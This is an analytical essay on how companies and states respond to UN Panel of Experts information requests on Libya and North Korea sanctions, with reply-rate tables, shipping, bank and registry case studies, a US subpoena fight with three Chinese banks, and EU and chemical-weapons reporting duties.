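Between October 2019 and October 2024, companies answered 157 of the 290 letters the Libya panel sent them, or about 54%. The panel lists its letters by recipient in an annex to its reports, so anyone can check the totals and see which companies answered. This rate is far too low for an investigation that needs several answers in a row.

### Five years of letters

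The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) lists 116 letters to companies from February 2020 to February 2021 and 62 replies, a reply rate of 53%. States replied at a similar rate, with 116 replies to 205 letters. The panel's 2022 report, which covers the next reporting period, lists 26 replies to 48 letters to companies, and its 2023 report lists 22 replies to 41. The 2024 report lists 24 replies from companies to 43 letters, while states answered only 50 of 126.

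| Period | Companies' replies | Rate | States' replies | Rate | Rate for states other than Libya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2020 to Feb 2021 | 62 of 116 | 53% | 116 of 205 | 57% | 61% |
| May 2021 to Apr 2022 | 26 of 48 | 54% | 56 of 113 | 50% | 60% |
| Jul 2022 to Jul 2023 | 22 of 41 | 54% | 47 of 108 | 44% | 51% |
| Nov 2023 to Oct 2024 | 24 of 43 | 56% | 50 of 126 | 40% | 39% |

The 290 letters also include 42 from three shorter periods, to which companies sent 23 replies.

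The companies' reply rate hardly changed in four years, although the panel's members and most of the firms they wrote to were different by the end. Some of that steadiness must be luck, because the last figure is based on only 43 letters, and four more replies would have raised it by nine percentage points.

The reply rate for states fell in every period. Libya complicates the comparison with companies, because it received 95 of the 552 letters to states in the table and answered only 22. The other states answered 247 of 457 (54%), the same rate as companies over the same four periods. Governments have diplomats in New York whose job includes dealing with UN letters, and the Security Council uses firmer verbs for states than for banks, but neither seems to have made states more likely than companies to reply.

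The fall happened because several countries answered a smaller share of their letters. Italy replied to all six letters it received up to February 2021, four of six in 2022–23 and one of six in 2023–24. The United Arab Emirates replied to nine of 18 in 2020–21 and later to none of three. Libya did not cause the fall, since its record improved to 11 replies out of 25 in the last period.

By 2023–24 companies were replying more often than states, by 16 percentage points. This is weak evidence that companies are more responsive, because seven fewer replies from them would have closed the gap, and in the first two periods they replied slightly less often than states other than Libya.

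### Fifteen letters to one law firm

One recipient of many letters can shift the response rate. In 2020–21, the United Arab Emirates office of the law firm Holman Fenwick Willan received 15 of the 116 letters to companies and answered 12. Other companies answered 50 of 101, so excluding the firm lowers the company response rate from 53% to 50%. In the few months before that, the firm answered 11 of 12 letters, and excluding it lowers the rate from 58% to 42%.

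Lawyers usually write for clients, so those letters may represent a few clients or even one. If a panel counts 12 replies as 12 cooperative companies, its count could be much too high.

Other years have smaller versions of the same problem. Space Cargo answered all six letters sent to it in 2021–22, and without it the company rate would have been 48%. Bank ABC, which the 2024 table also lists separately as Arab Banking Corporation, answered all five of the letters sent to it. Excluding it leaves 19 replies to 38 letters, or half.

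One reason to expect this pattern is that a useful answer tends to raise new questions, so a firm that replies is likely to get another letter, and its later replies raise the rate. Reminders could lower the rate if the panel logs them as new letters. In 2020–21 one Turkish shipping company and one Greek firm each received three letters and answered none, but the table doesn't show whether the second and third were reminders.

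Counting firms instead of letters avoids most of this. The panel wrote to about 70 firms in 2020–21, and 39 (56%) answered at least once. In the following periods, 19 of 37 firms did so, then 21 of 34, then 17 of 35 if Bank ABC is counted once. Altogether, about 55% of firms answered, counting each firm once for every period in which the panel wrote to it. The law firm inflated the count for one year, but it doesn't change the overall finding that a little over half reply.

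This measure overstates how often letters are answered, because a firm that answers one letter and ignores three counts as having answered. One American law firm did this in 2022–23.

### Can the totals be trusted?

Some of the panel's figures don't add up. For October 2019 to February 2020, it reports sending 36 letters to companies, but lists 21 replies and 16 letters "awaiting reply", which makes 37. The following year's table counts one letter to South Africa as neither answered nor awaiting an answer. The 2024 report has the same fault in Malta's row, which lists two letters, one reply and nothing outstanding. As a result, the replies and outstanding letters for all states add up to 125, although the panel sent 126.

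In May 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya also corrected Italy's number of replies from zero to one. If the printed total of 116 replies from states was calculated using the original figure, it should be 117.

None of these slips changes a rate by more than about three percentage points, and the rows for letters and replies in the 2022, 2023 and 2024 reports add up to the printed totals. A mismatch in dates in the 2024 report could matter more. The heading of its main company table gives an end date of 12 May 2024, but the note below the table gives 31 October. If the heading were right, the company figures would cover about six months, while the state figures cover nearly a year. The note is probably correct, because it is more detailed and agrees with the table for states.

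The rules for what counts as late also differ between reports. In 2021 the panel included letters with replies due before 15 February and counted answers until 24 February. In 2022 its cut-off was the last date on which any reply was due, so it seems to have allowed no extra time for the latest letters. In 2024 it allowed one extra week. A difference of two or three points between years could therefore come from the different cut-offs alone.

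### What the panel does not count

Some letters listed as "awaiting reply" may have been answered too late for the report. In the last period, 19 letters to companies were listed this way. If companies had answered five of them in November 2024, the true response rate would have been 67%, but the published table would not show it. The figures are best read as the share of letters answered in time for the report.

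An unanswered letter can leave a basic question open. During 2020 the Sudanese authorities announced the arrest of at least 820 people allegedly on their way to Libya to work as mercenaries. The panel asked Sudan how they had been recruited, what route they were taking and who had arranged the journey. It received no response, and could not determine whether they were migrants, victims of people smugglers or fighters. Sudan answered none of the panel's six letters in that period.

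A recipient that ignores the panel's letters in one period may answer them in the next. The forces that control eastern Libya answered none of the eight letters the panel recorded sending them between October 2019 and April 2022. They then answered three of six in 2022–23 and all six in 2023–24. The early silence had a partly practical cause. In July 2020 their contact person told the panel that a new committee was taking over, but nobody supplied the committee's contact details.

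The tables leave out cooperation in conversation. The 2024 report names HSBC and Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds and settles securities, among the institutions the panel consulted, but the company table lists no letter to either. The United States answered none of five letters in that period, yet its State Department and Treasury spoke to the panel online. In 2022–23 Liberia had left one letter unanswered, while the Liberian Shipping Registry took part in an online consultation.

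The log therefore understates how many organisations were willing to talk, but it is less clear whether it understates how much evidence they supplied. A conversation can point an investigator to the right ship or account. However, a panel needs the invoice to prove who bought engine 4471 in the invented case.

The panel has no separate table for registries, so it probably counted letters about their files under states. The British Virgin Islands, Bermuda, the Isle of Man and the Bahamas, which register many foreign-owned companies, ships or aircraft, answered all ten letters they received between October 2019 and February 2021. Panama, one of the largest flag states, answered two of four. Sierra Leone, Moldova and Tanzania, whose flags also appear on foreign-owned ships, received one letter each and answered none. The panel doesn't give the subject of each letter, and some may not have concerned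 a registry. Still, the ten answers out of ten suggest that some places with a large registration business reply fairly dependably.

### North Korea and the empty reply

The panel on North Korea gave a much vaguer figure. According to the UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2021), more than half of its requests for information were unanswered. The summary containing this figure doesn't give the number of letters or break them down by type of recipient. The figure comes straight after a complaint about patchy cooperation from member states, so it probably covers mostly requests to governments. But the panel had also asked universities for information, and may have included those requests.

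Six months later, the UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2022) extended the complaint to "some Member States, entities and individuals", but this time the summary gave no figure. Quoting "more than half" as the share of companies that ignored the panel would be wrong.

It is still useful as a rough check on the Libya figures. Counting companies, states and other organisations together, the Libya panel received replies to 182 of its 330 letters (55%) in 2020–21 and 81 of 177 (46%) in 2023–24. In the later period, more than half of its requests also went unanswered. The two panels' response rates were therefore roughly similar, although they had different targets and different political enemies.

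The North Korea reports are more useful for showing what replies contain. In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts identified 11 scientific papers from 2019 that North Korean institutions had published with Chinese universities. The panel was worried about research on composite structures and vibration, which has ordinary industrial uses but is also essential for designing missiles and nuclear equipment. It wrote to China to ask about the nature of the studies, and China answered that there were no prohibited exchanges or joint studies.

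A table like the Libya panel's would count that as one letter and one reply, even though the sentence quoted from China's answer doesn't identify the subject of any of the 11 papers or the people who worked on it. The panel asked China again for its next report, after finding 16 joint papers published between 2017 and 2019 and at least seven North Korean scientists who seemed to hold posts at universities in both countries. China's answer was nearly the same, except that it now referred to an investigation.

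A short denial may be true, but the panel can't test it because it contains no name, date or document to compare with other evidence. The panel got more detail from four universities in Cuba, Indonesia, Syria and Viet Nam that North Korea's Kim Il Sung University had listed as partners. They said their exchanges covered only law, language, tourism and education. That is only their word, but an investigator could check it against course lists or visa records.

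The panel can also wait a long time for replies to these inquiries. In August 2021 it was expecting answers from other universities about their links with North Korean ones. In its next report it was still waiting for information it had requested earlier on the subject. An "awaiting reply" column can therefore include letters that have been there for half a year as well as those that are merely late.

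One of the 22 company replies in the Libya log for 2022–23 may not have come from the company. A footnote appears to mean that a government, which had received a copy of the letter, answered in its place. The panel doesn't grade replies, so the tables don't show how many contained the records it had asked for. Its list of warning signs for suspicious flights includes limited and inaccurate answers from airlines, which suggests that it has received some of both.

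### Four answers in a row

Suppose a panel has to trace a cargo through four firms, and learns the name of each firm only from the one before. If each firm has a 56% chance of answering, which is the company rate for 2023–24, and decides independently of the others, then of 100 such traces, 56 would get past the first letter, about 31 the second, 18 the third and 10 the fourth.

The chance of getting all six records in the engine case would be only about 3%. If one reply in five contained nothing useful, the chance of a useful answer to any one letter would fall to about 45%, and the chance of four useful answers in a row to 4%.

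The same arithmetic would apply if an AI monitor tried to trace a batch of AI chips by writing in turn to the vendor, a distributor, an importer and a data-centre operator, none of whom had to answer.

Panels are also limited by time. The last letters in the 2021 log went out on 18 January, with replies due before 15 February, four weeks later. A trace that takes four letters, each sent after the previous one is answered, would last about 16 weeks even if everyone replied on time. That could use up half of the seven or eight months that some panels have left for investigation.

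The 10% figure depends heavily on the doubtful assumption that firms answer independently of each other. Firms in the same deal may share a director (as two do in the engine case), a lawyer or a national secrecy law, and those that do tend to all answer or all stay silent. If all four firms in a trace always behaved alike, the panel would complete 56% of its traces.

The firms in a chain are also probably not all equally likely to answer. If three ordinary transport firms each answered 70% of the time and a dealer with something to hide answered 14% of the time, the average would still be 56%, but the panel would get all four answers only about 5% of the time.

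A last example, again with invented figures, combines the two problems. Suppose half the cargoes a panel investigates are innocent, and each firm handling them has a 90% chance of answering. The other half belong to smugglers, and each firm handling those has a 22% chance. The average chance of an answer is again 56%. The panel would complete about a third of all its traces, which is far better than 10%. But it would complete about 66% of the traces for innocent cargoes and only about 0.2% of those for smugglers' cargoes.

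## Which firms answer, which refuse, and why?

Companies that handled a suspect cargo unknowingly have something to gain by answering a panel, and many answer in detail. The panel tends to get no further than the next company in the chain, which probably knew more. The North Korea panel's reports show this better than the Libya panel's tables, because they quote replies and name many of the firms that sent none. They rarely explain why a firm didn't reply.

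### Forwarders and ship operators

Müller + Partner, the German freight forwarder that did not answer the North Korea panel, had a small part in a case about shops in Pyongyang. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) was investigating OCN and T Specialist, related Singapore companies whose goods were on sale there. OCN first told the panel that it had stopped shipping to North Korea in late 2012 and did not know how its goods still got in. When the panel asked why it had then started selling Yamaha, Seiko and Montblanc products to China, where those brands already had distributors, OCN admitted knowing that the goods went on to North Korea. It also supplied invoices for sales to two Chinese companies that appeared to be freight forwarders.

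In December 2017 the panel began asking Müller + Partner about its role in the logistics, and about 14 months later it was still waiting for an answer. By then it could show who had sold the goods and that the seller had known their destination, but it could not say what the German firm had carried, or for whom. The firm may well have known nothing about North Korea, since OCN shipped to the Chinese port of Dalian. Germany was chairing the sanctions committee, as NK News pointed out, so the firm is unlikely to have kept silent to please its government.

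OCN replied even though it was much more deeply involved than the forwarder. Singapore's investigators had held its papers since December 2017, which may have made denial pointless. But its answers needed checking. OCN told the panel that its manager in Pyongyang drew no salary, while Singapore put his pay package at between about S$92,000 and S$113,000 a year from 2012 to 2015. Both could be true if, as OCN claimed, it deducted the value of his work from money he owed.

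In July 2018 the Netherlands told the panel that it had seized Belarusian vodka it suspected was bound for North Korea. The shipping papers named Liaoning Danxing, a Chinese forwarder that the panel already suspected of sending Mercedes limousines to North Korea, and a second company with the same phone number and address. Neither replied to the panel's questions about the shipment. The Georgian company that had bought the vodka claimed it was for online sale in China, but sent none of the correspondence or payment records that the panel wanted. It named a Chinese trading partner, which didn't reply either. Without these answers, the panel still could not establish where the vodka was going by the time of its March 2019 report.

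The panel had more success with Qingdao Global Shipping, a ship operator. In April 2018 Indonesia detained the North Korean ship *Wise Honest* with about 25,500 tons of coal on board. A contract named a Hong Kong company as the seller of the coal and Enermax, a South Korean company, as the buyer. The Hong Kong company told the panel it did not know where the contract had come from. Enermax claimed it had agreed to buy Indonesian coal from a local broker, but that the emails no longer existed.

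The panel then found a payment to Qingdao Global from an account that had funded the ship's dealings (UN Panel of Experts, August 2019). Qingdao Global said the money was compensation for coal that its ship had never received, and sent supporting documents. The documents showed a plan to carry the coal to Pohang in South Korea, and the volume and value matched the disputed contract. This let the panel link the contract to a planned voyage, although one party had disowned the contract and the other had no records to offer.

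### Manufacturers

A manufacturer can often identify a product and say roughly when it was made, but it seldom knows who has it now. When a Rolls-Royce Phantom appeared in Pyongyang in October 2018, the UN Panel of Experts sent Rolls-Royce and its parent company, BMW, a list of the car's distinguishing features. Rolls-Royce replied that it seemed to be a long-wheelbase model built at its Goodwood factory between August 2012 and February 2017. Toyota said some Lexus cars seen at a Korean summit were made between January 2012 and July 2015. The UN has banned exports of luxury goods to North Korea since 2006, so these dates show that the cars arrived after the ban.

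The companies needed a vehicle identification number to find the first buyer, but the panel had only photographs. Only North Koreans could read the numbers on the cars. Singapore told the panel that it had asked for the chassis and engine numbers of the limousines at the June 2018 summit there, and that North Korean officials had refused for "national security reasons".

A manufacturer willing to answer may still lose track of its goods after the first sale. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Continues Nuclear and Missile Development; Kim Imports Maybach via Busan* reports that the Swiss company ABB could not say how its robots had reached a North Korean factory, and pointed to the large market in used robots.

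The clearest example of an unresolved inquiry involves Shanghai Zhen Tai, a Chinese instrument supplier. A government had given the UN Panel of Experts documents indicating that a sanctioned North Korean buyer got pressure sensors with nuclear uses from the company in 2013 and 2016. The panel asked China for the company's sales, customs and financial records, its catalogues and its letters to the buyer's Hong Kong firm. China replied that Zhen Tai had no export licence and had never exported anything, directly or through an agent. That could be true even if Zhen Tai had sold the sensors inside China to someone who then took them abroad, so the panel could neither confirm the sales nor rule them out.

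The Libya panel's tables show replies from Toyota and Mitsubishi but none from Nissan. All three are large Japanese companies with reputations to protect, so neither size nor nationality explains the difference. The tables list no reason for it.

### Flag and company registries

Flag registries can tell a panel who owns a ship and whether its papers are genuine. In August 2018 the UN Panel of Experts wrote to Panama about two tankers that had met North Korean ships at sea. Panama replied on 2 November that it had removed one from its register on 6 September and had begun removing the other, the *New Regent*, on 4 September. It also identified the *New Regent*'s registered owner as a company in the British Virgin Islands. The dates suggest that the panel's letter prompted both removals.

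The UN Panel of Experts (2020) reported that the *New Regent* delivered fuel to the North Korean port of Nampo in 2019, even though the ship had already lost its flag and faced a worldwide port ban.

Sierra Leone answered none of the panel's letters about a third tanker. The panel recommended sanctions anyway because it had photographs of that ship with a North Korean one. Sierra Leone's silence mattered more later, because six tankers under its flag delivered fuel to Nampo in 2019, according to the panel's 2020 report. Answers from the registry might have helped the panel find out who was behind them.

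The *Yuk Tung*, a tanker under UN sanctions, had been sailing with an Equatorial Guinean certificate in a false name. The UN Panel of Experts asked Equatorial Guinea whether someone had forged the certificate or tricked the registry into issuing it. Equatorial Guinea did not answer, so the panel could not tell whether to look for a forger or to pursue the registry's file, which might identify the applicant.

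Company registries vary just as much. When the panel asked about the owner of another tanker, the *Unica*, the British Virgin Islands authority confirmed when the company was formed and gave further information on the ship's ownership, according to the UN Panel of Experts. China was less helpful about four Hong Kong companies. The panel had bank records showing that they had paid $45 million to Sino Global, a Taiwanese company, for oil that ended up in North Korea, according to Global Trade Review's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says*. When the panel asked who really owned the four companies, the Chinese authorities replied that they had found no involvement by the companies in trade with North Korea, and questioned the panel's sources. The panel did not learn who the owners were.

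Some governments friendly to the panel's work still have trouble answering. The panel concluded that a company incorporated in the United Kingdom had violated the sanctions, but the British government could say only that it was looking into the matter, according to Lloyd's List's *UN calls for more robust monitoring of subterfuge shipping*.

### Insurers and banks

The UN Panel of Experts got its best evidence from insurers through a survey in 2018. It wrote to all the liability insurers that had served foreign ships caught in illegal transfers and asked how they checked that their clients weren't supplying North Korea. None that replied said it monitored ships' tracking signals. The replies allowed the panel to show a gap across the industry, and it recommended that governments consider requiring insurers to screen the signals and add a clause about ships that switch them off.

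These questions were about the insurers' own practices. A request for one client's policy file, such as the file that would reveal the undeclared port call in the engine case, is much more sensitive. The published findings omit the number and names of insurers that ignored the survey, so it is unclear whether an insurer's failure to answer has ever stopped a case.

Bank records often reached the UN's North Korea panel through governments, which can order a bank to produce them. The Philippines gave the panel audit documents, bank correspondence and security-camera footage to help trace $81 million that, according to the United States, North Korean hackers had stolen from Bangladesh's central bank. The panel could follow the money through bank accounts and a remittance business to casinos, but most of it is still missing. According to the panel, Italy gave it the balance, €4,071.16, of an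 account that received rent from a flat in Rome. The flat belonged to an agent of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence service, and the Italian finance ministry told the tenant to stop paying him.

The UN Panel of Experts learned that when another country closed the accounts of two of the bureau's agents, some of the money moved to a Shanghai account in the name of one agent's wife. The panel asked China about this account, and China answered that it had not found any account opened by the bureau. This did not address the question, because agents use relatives' names to keep the bureau's name off the paperwork.

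A bank can also answer with a conclusion but no records. Winson, a Singapore oil trader involved in the Sino Global case, pointed out that the banks that sent the $45 million had reported no evidence of North Korean involvement, according to Global Trade Review. The banks may be right, but they could see only a payment between trading companies, not where the oil went.

### Reasons given and reasons guessed

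The stated reasons come only from firms that wrote back, so the motives of firms that never replied are mostly guesswork.

| Reason for giving little or nothing | Who gave it in these cases | How convincing it is |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can't identify or trace the product | Rolls-Royce, Toyota, Daimler, ABB | Fairly, for goods that people resell |
| The records no longer exist | Enermax, a Singapore ship broker | Hard to check |
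| Another investigation is under way | OCN, a Taiwanese ship manager | Fairly, because a panel can ask the investigators |
| Bank secrecy, client confidentiality or data protection | Nobody | Inferred, but likely for banks and insurers |
| Fear of liability or of being named | Nobody | Inferred, but likely |
| The home government's wish | Nobody | Inferred, with little direct evidence |
| Cost | Nobody | Inferred, and most likely for small firms |
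| Nobody is left to answer | Nobody, but company records show it | Strong |

Secrecy is a plausible reason for banks to refuse. In many countries, a bank that discloses a customer's account without a legal order risks breaking the law or its contract, and a panel's letter is not a legal order. The Security Council's reminder about the confidentiality of Libyan banking data also suggests that diplomats expect banks to raise this problem.

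Firms also have good reason to fear liability. A New Zealand court fined the aircraft maker Pacific Aerospace NZ$74,805 in 2018 for indirectly exporting spare parts to North Korea. An email from its Chinese partner proved that the company had known where the aircraft was. A lawyer whose client held such an email would probably advise against sending it to a panel. Ricart asks whether companies can invoke human rights norms against panels at all, and that uncertainty makes it safer for them not to answer.

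Most of the evidence about governments' wishes concerns replies that a government made in a company's place, as China did for Zhen Tai. Such a reply may shield the company, or the government may simply think the panel should deal with states. China also complained that the panel's information on suspected coal ships lacked "timeliness" and was too vague to investigate. The complaint has some merit, because the panel can receive its evidence late. In November 2018, one government gave it pictures of transfers that had taken place between June and August.

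The effort of answering is the least documented motive for refusing. A well-run shipping company may already have the necessary papers in one file, but a small one would have to search for them, and it gains nothing by answering if nobody suspects it.

Shell companies, which exist on paper but have no real business, are a different problem because there may be nobody to persuade. One tanker in the UN Panel of Experts' 2020 report belonged to a Hong Kong company that existed for only 16 months. Another tanker was sold in May 2019, and its seller and buyer dissolved on the same day that November. By comparison, the panel had been waiting about 14 months for an answer from Müller + Partner.

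When a shell company disappears, the agent that set it up may be the only one left to ask. The UN Panel of Experts (2018) called such agents a "key vulnerability" in the financial sanctions. But an agent may not know much. A Taiwanese firm told the panel that a "Mr. Lai" had asked it to create the company behind the *Yuk Tung*'s false papers, and that it was no longer in contact with him.

### Does asking give power to the people who are asked?

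Aurel Niederberger argues in *Investigative ignorance in international investigations* (2018) that seeking knowledge can reduce an investigator's power by making the investigator dependent on others. Staying ignorant becomes a sensible strategy if asking would strengthen people the investigator doesn't want to strengthen. Scholars have usually studied how political knowledge gives power to those who have it.

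Niederberger expects this to happen most when an international body gets involved in a local political crisis. The body knows little about the place, its investigators are often the first of its members to deal directly with people there, and it wants to consolidate its own power rather than delegate it. Niederberger compared how UN panels investigate and found support for the argument.

The North Korea cases illustrate the panel's dependence on others for answers. It needed North Korean officials to read out the numbers on North Korean cars and China to say who owned the four Hong Kong companies. Asking can also alert the people under investigation. In May 2018 the UN Panel of Experts wrote to the United Arab Emirates about an Abu Dhabi gallery that sold North Korean art. The gallery's web pages then went offline, and in December its door had a sign about a renovation. The Emirates later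 told the panel that it had closed the gallery. The letter may therefore have helped to enforce the sanctions, but the panel lost a public source of information.

The UN Panel of Experts may also have granted firms anonymity in return for cooperation. In the fuel delivery cases in its 2020 report, it named several shipowners that had not replied, but referred to a helpful one only as the owner of "supplier vessel A". It didn't explain why, and it also left unnamed some companies that had not obviously helped. Still, if firms come to expect anonymity for cooperating, they gain some control over what a panel publishes.

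But panels depend on a firm's cooperation only up to a point. Enermax's lack of emails could not block the coal investigation, because Qingdao Global had papers about the same cargo. Firms also sometimes need the panel, since a favourable finding can protect their business.

The idea that panels choose ignorance is harder to test on these cases. The North Korea panel wrote even to a suspected arms dealer, which doesn't look like avoiding questions, but its reports don't list the letters it decided against sending. The Libya panel comes closest to choosing ignorance when it skips the "opportunity to reply", giving up an answer to avoid helping the person it is investigating.

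### The case for relying on goodwill

The best argument for voluntary cooperation is that reputable firms benefit from answering, and may offer more than lawmakers would think to demand. In October 2018 the *Yuk Tung*, disguised as another ship, took on 57,623 barrels of fuel worth $5.7 million. Hin Leong, a large Singapore oil trader, had agreed to supply the fuel to another Singapore company, Yuantai. Both opened their records to the UN Panel of Experts, which concluded that Hin Leong had been an "unwitting party". A trader that depends on banks for credit has good reason to want such a finding. Hin Leong also told the panel that it had stopped ship-to-ship transfers in the East China Sea.

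The owner of "supplier vessel A", a South Korean tanker that had pumped fuel into a ship bound for Nampo, gave the UN Panel of Experts everything it asked for. The records included signed delivery receipts, the receiving ship's written pledge about the fuel's final destination, payment records and photographs of the flow meters. The owner had collected these as a precaution. A law listing the records firms must hand over might well require receipts and payment records but would probably not mention photographs of flow meters.

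Firms can also offer expert judgement, which a court can't easily compel, though it can force an engineer to produce a drawing. After hackers attacked the UN Panel of Experts, the panel reported that Microsoft had identified them as a group associated with a state. Engineers at two Ukrainian rocket firms told the panel that nobody could develop a new missile engine from an existing one within two years without design and technical support.

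Companies are less likely to cooperate voluntarily when it costs them money. In May 2018 the panel wrote to Hin Leong to suggest a contract clause requiring buyers to prove where their fuel ended up. Hin Leong had not adopted the clause when the *Yuk Tung* took on its cargo five months later. The company was open about the deal afterwards, when this helped to clear its name.

The more serious weakness is that the firms most involved in a suspected breach have the least reason to answer. In each of these cases, the firm or person that stayed silent was closer to the suspected breach than the one that helped.

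| Case | Who helped | Who did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| The *Yuk Tung*'s fuel | Hin Leong and Yuantai, the sellers | Golden Luxury, Yuantai's customer |
| An Indian-flagged tanker that supplied a ship bound for Nampo | The tanker's owner | The company that had chartered it |
| The *Wan Heng 11*, which ended up under North Korea's flag | The Chinese owner, which was trying to get the ship back | The charterer's representative |
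| The *Tianyou*, which delivered fuel to Nampo | The former management company | The registered owner that sold it |

These four cases don't prove a general rule, and the evidence is somewhat circular, since Golden Luxury is suspected partly because it didn't answer. But the pattern fits the incentives, because replying can clear an innocent firm's name but supplies evidence against a guilty one.

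Firms that answer can also give wrong evidence, because a suspect may have deceived them. The owner of the Indian-flagged tanker at first told the UN Panel of Experts that its ship had supplied the *Yun Hong 18*, as the charterer's papers showed. After talking to the ship's master, the owner volunteered a correction that the ship had in fact supplied the *Yun Hong 8*, which had been making deliveries to Nampo. The master had gone along with the false name under pressure from the charterer's representative on board. The panel still had no reply from the charterer about who had given the orders.

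Some deeply involved firms do reply, usually with an innocent explanation. A Taiwanese ship manager told the UN Panel of Experts that its tanker had used its fuel hoses to give a North Korean ship drinking water. A Hong Kong company gave the same explanation for another tanker. The panel reminded the Hong Kong company that the sanctions ban ship-to-ship transfers of any cargo with North Korean vessels, so the company had in effect admitted a violation.

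## What changes when answering is compulsory?

A company that ignores a legal order from its own government risks a penalty, so it has good reason to answer. An order from a foreign government is much easier to resist, as US prosecutors found with three Chinese banks. International bodies mostly avoid this problem by having each member state collect reports from its own companies. One such body receives declarations covering more than 5,000 chemical sites this way. Many of these declarations contain errors, and a dishonest government can still file a false one.

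### Three banks and a North Korean front company

In December 2017 the US government subpoenaed three Chinese banks for their records on a Hong Kong front company that had allegedly moved US dollars for a North Korean state business. The published court papers omit the banks' names, but according to Zagaris (2019), earlier reports had identified them as the Bank of Communications, China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. The government did not suspect the banks of wrongdoing.

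The front company could deal in dollars because its banks had correspondent accounts, which foreign banks keep at US banks so that their customers can make dollar payments. The subpoenas covered account statements, signature cards and records of transfers from 2012 to 2017, according to the appeal judge Tatel (2019) in *In re Sealed Case*. Such records, like the payment message in the engine case, could show who paid for a cargo.

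Two of the banks had US branches, and to open them had agreed that federal courts could hear cases against them under US banking law. They received subpoenas from a grand jury, a group of citizens that meets in secret to examine evidence of possible crimes. The last bank had no US branch, so the Attorney General used the Patriot Act, a 2001 law that allows subpoenas to foreign banks for records related to their US correspondent accounts. The appeal judges held that keeping such accounts gave the bank enough of a connection to the United States, even though the records were in China.

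The banks replied that Chinese law forbade them to comply. They could give records to foreign investigators only through a legal assistance agreement from 2000, under which each government asks the other to collect evidence. The US government conceded that the banks would break at least some Chinese laws if they handed over records outside the agreement. China's Ministry of Justice promised the court in a letter that it would deal promptly with any request made under the agreement.

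The Americans refused to try. Over the previous decade they had sent China 50 requests for bank records under the agreement. China produced no records for 35 of them, and the Americans found most of its answers to the other 15 inadequate or late. An FBI agent told the court that China had agreed to cooperate in a nearly identical case about North Korea but never handed anything over.

US judges weigh such conflicts under a principle called comity, or respect for other countries' laws. The US interest in stopping North Korea's nuclear weapons programme counted most heavily against the banks, along with the precision of the request and the importance of the records. The court also considered, in the banks' favour, their good faith and the foreign origin of the records. Tatel called the decision "a hard call". In 1987 the same appeals court had refused to punish a bank in a rather similar position,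 though in an ordinary criminal case.

The trial judge, Howell, had ordered the three banks to comply by 28 March 2019, and none did. In April she held them all in contempt of court and set fines of $50,000 a day each (*In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations*, Howell, 2019). One bank argued that it had substantially complied by collecting and preserving the records. Howell answered that "stashing documents somewhere in its facilities" was no response to a subpoena. She suspended the fines during the appeal. On 30 July the appeals court unanimously upheld the contempt orders.

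Nineteen months after the subpoenas, the banks had still not produced the records. There seems to be no public account of whether they later did, which is unsurprising because grand juries work in secret.

The fine was small for banks of this size. Over a full year, it would have cost each of them $18.25 million, and Howell warned that it might have to rise. Contempt of a grand jury subpoena also ends when the grand jury's term does, so a bank can gain by waiting, just as a company can outwait a panel. Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, which had no US branch, faced a more serious threat. It risked losing its access to dollars, according to The Washington Post's *US judge holds three Chinese banks in contempt for refusing to comply*. Under the Patriot Act, the government can make American banks close the correspondent accounts of a foreign bank that defies a subpoena.

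This kind of pressure works on firms that need the American market. US courts have often ordered Chinese banks to produce records since 2010, despite Chinese secrecy law, according to China Justice Observer's *A No-win Situation* (2019). Larkfield, the dealer in the engine case, took payment in dollars, so US prosecutors might get its payment records from its bank. They would have much less power over a firm that traded in another currency.

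None of this helps a UN panel directly. Prosecutors can't freely share grand jury material, and a 19-month dispute outlasts a panel's usual one-year term. In *Experts* (Lee, 2019), Joshua Stanton, a lawyer who helped draft US sanctions on North Korea, said that a coalition of willing states should coordinate their laws, information and enforcement. Such a coalition could use its members' subpoenas, but Michael Greenwald, a former US Treasury official, expected China and Russia to oppose it or water it down.

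### The European Union's reporting duty

EU sanctions regulations, which apply directly in every member state, require companies to report information without waiting for a subpoena. Under the regulations on Russia, people and firms must give their national authority any information that would help it apply the sanctions, such as details of frozen accounts, within two weeks of obtaining it. The authority passes the information to the European Commission. The regulations that put UN sanctions into EU law contain similar duties.

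A UN panel has no right to see this information. The regulations also restrict its use to the purpose it was supplied for, and a cautious official might take that as a reason not to share it. A government can still choose to share it, since the panel is trying to enforce the same sanctions. This may be how the North Korea panel learned the exact balance of a North Korean agent's account in Italy, although the Italian authorities could also have found it through their own investigation.

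Governments under the same EU rules respond to panels very differently. In 2023–24, Belgium answered all of the Libya panel's letters and Italy answered hardly any. The letters may have asked for different things, but the contrast suggests that a duty to report to a government does little to help a panel unless that government wants to pass the answers on.

### How a treaty reaches a factory

A treaty, like a Security Council decision, usually binds companies through national law. Each member state must report to an international body, so it passes a law requiring its companies to send their figures to a national authority, which forwards them to that body.

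The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the most developed systems of compulsory reporting. Many of the chemicals that could go into weapons also go into plastics, pesticides or medicines, so the Convention's 193 member states must declare parts of their ordinary chemical industry every year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, receives these declarations and inspects some of the sites.

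The Convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with wider industrial uses, and industry often makes those in Schedule 3 in large quantities. States must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of "discrete organic chemicals", a very broad class of carbon compounds. The threshold is 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are found in several chemical weapons.

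Suppose a British factory makes 250 tonnes a year of an organic chemical for paint. The chemical isn't on any of the schedules, but the amount is above the reporting threshold. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires the factory's owner to give the government the information it requests, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. The owner enters last year's production in a secure online database. Officials combine this with other companies' figures and must get the result to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. If the OPCW then picks the factory for an inspection, the Act also requires the owner to let the inspectors in.

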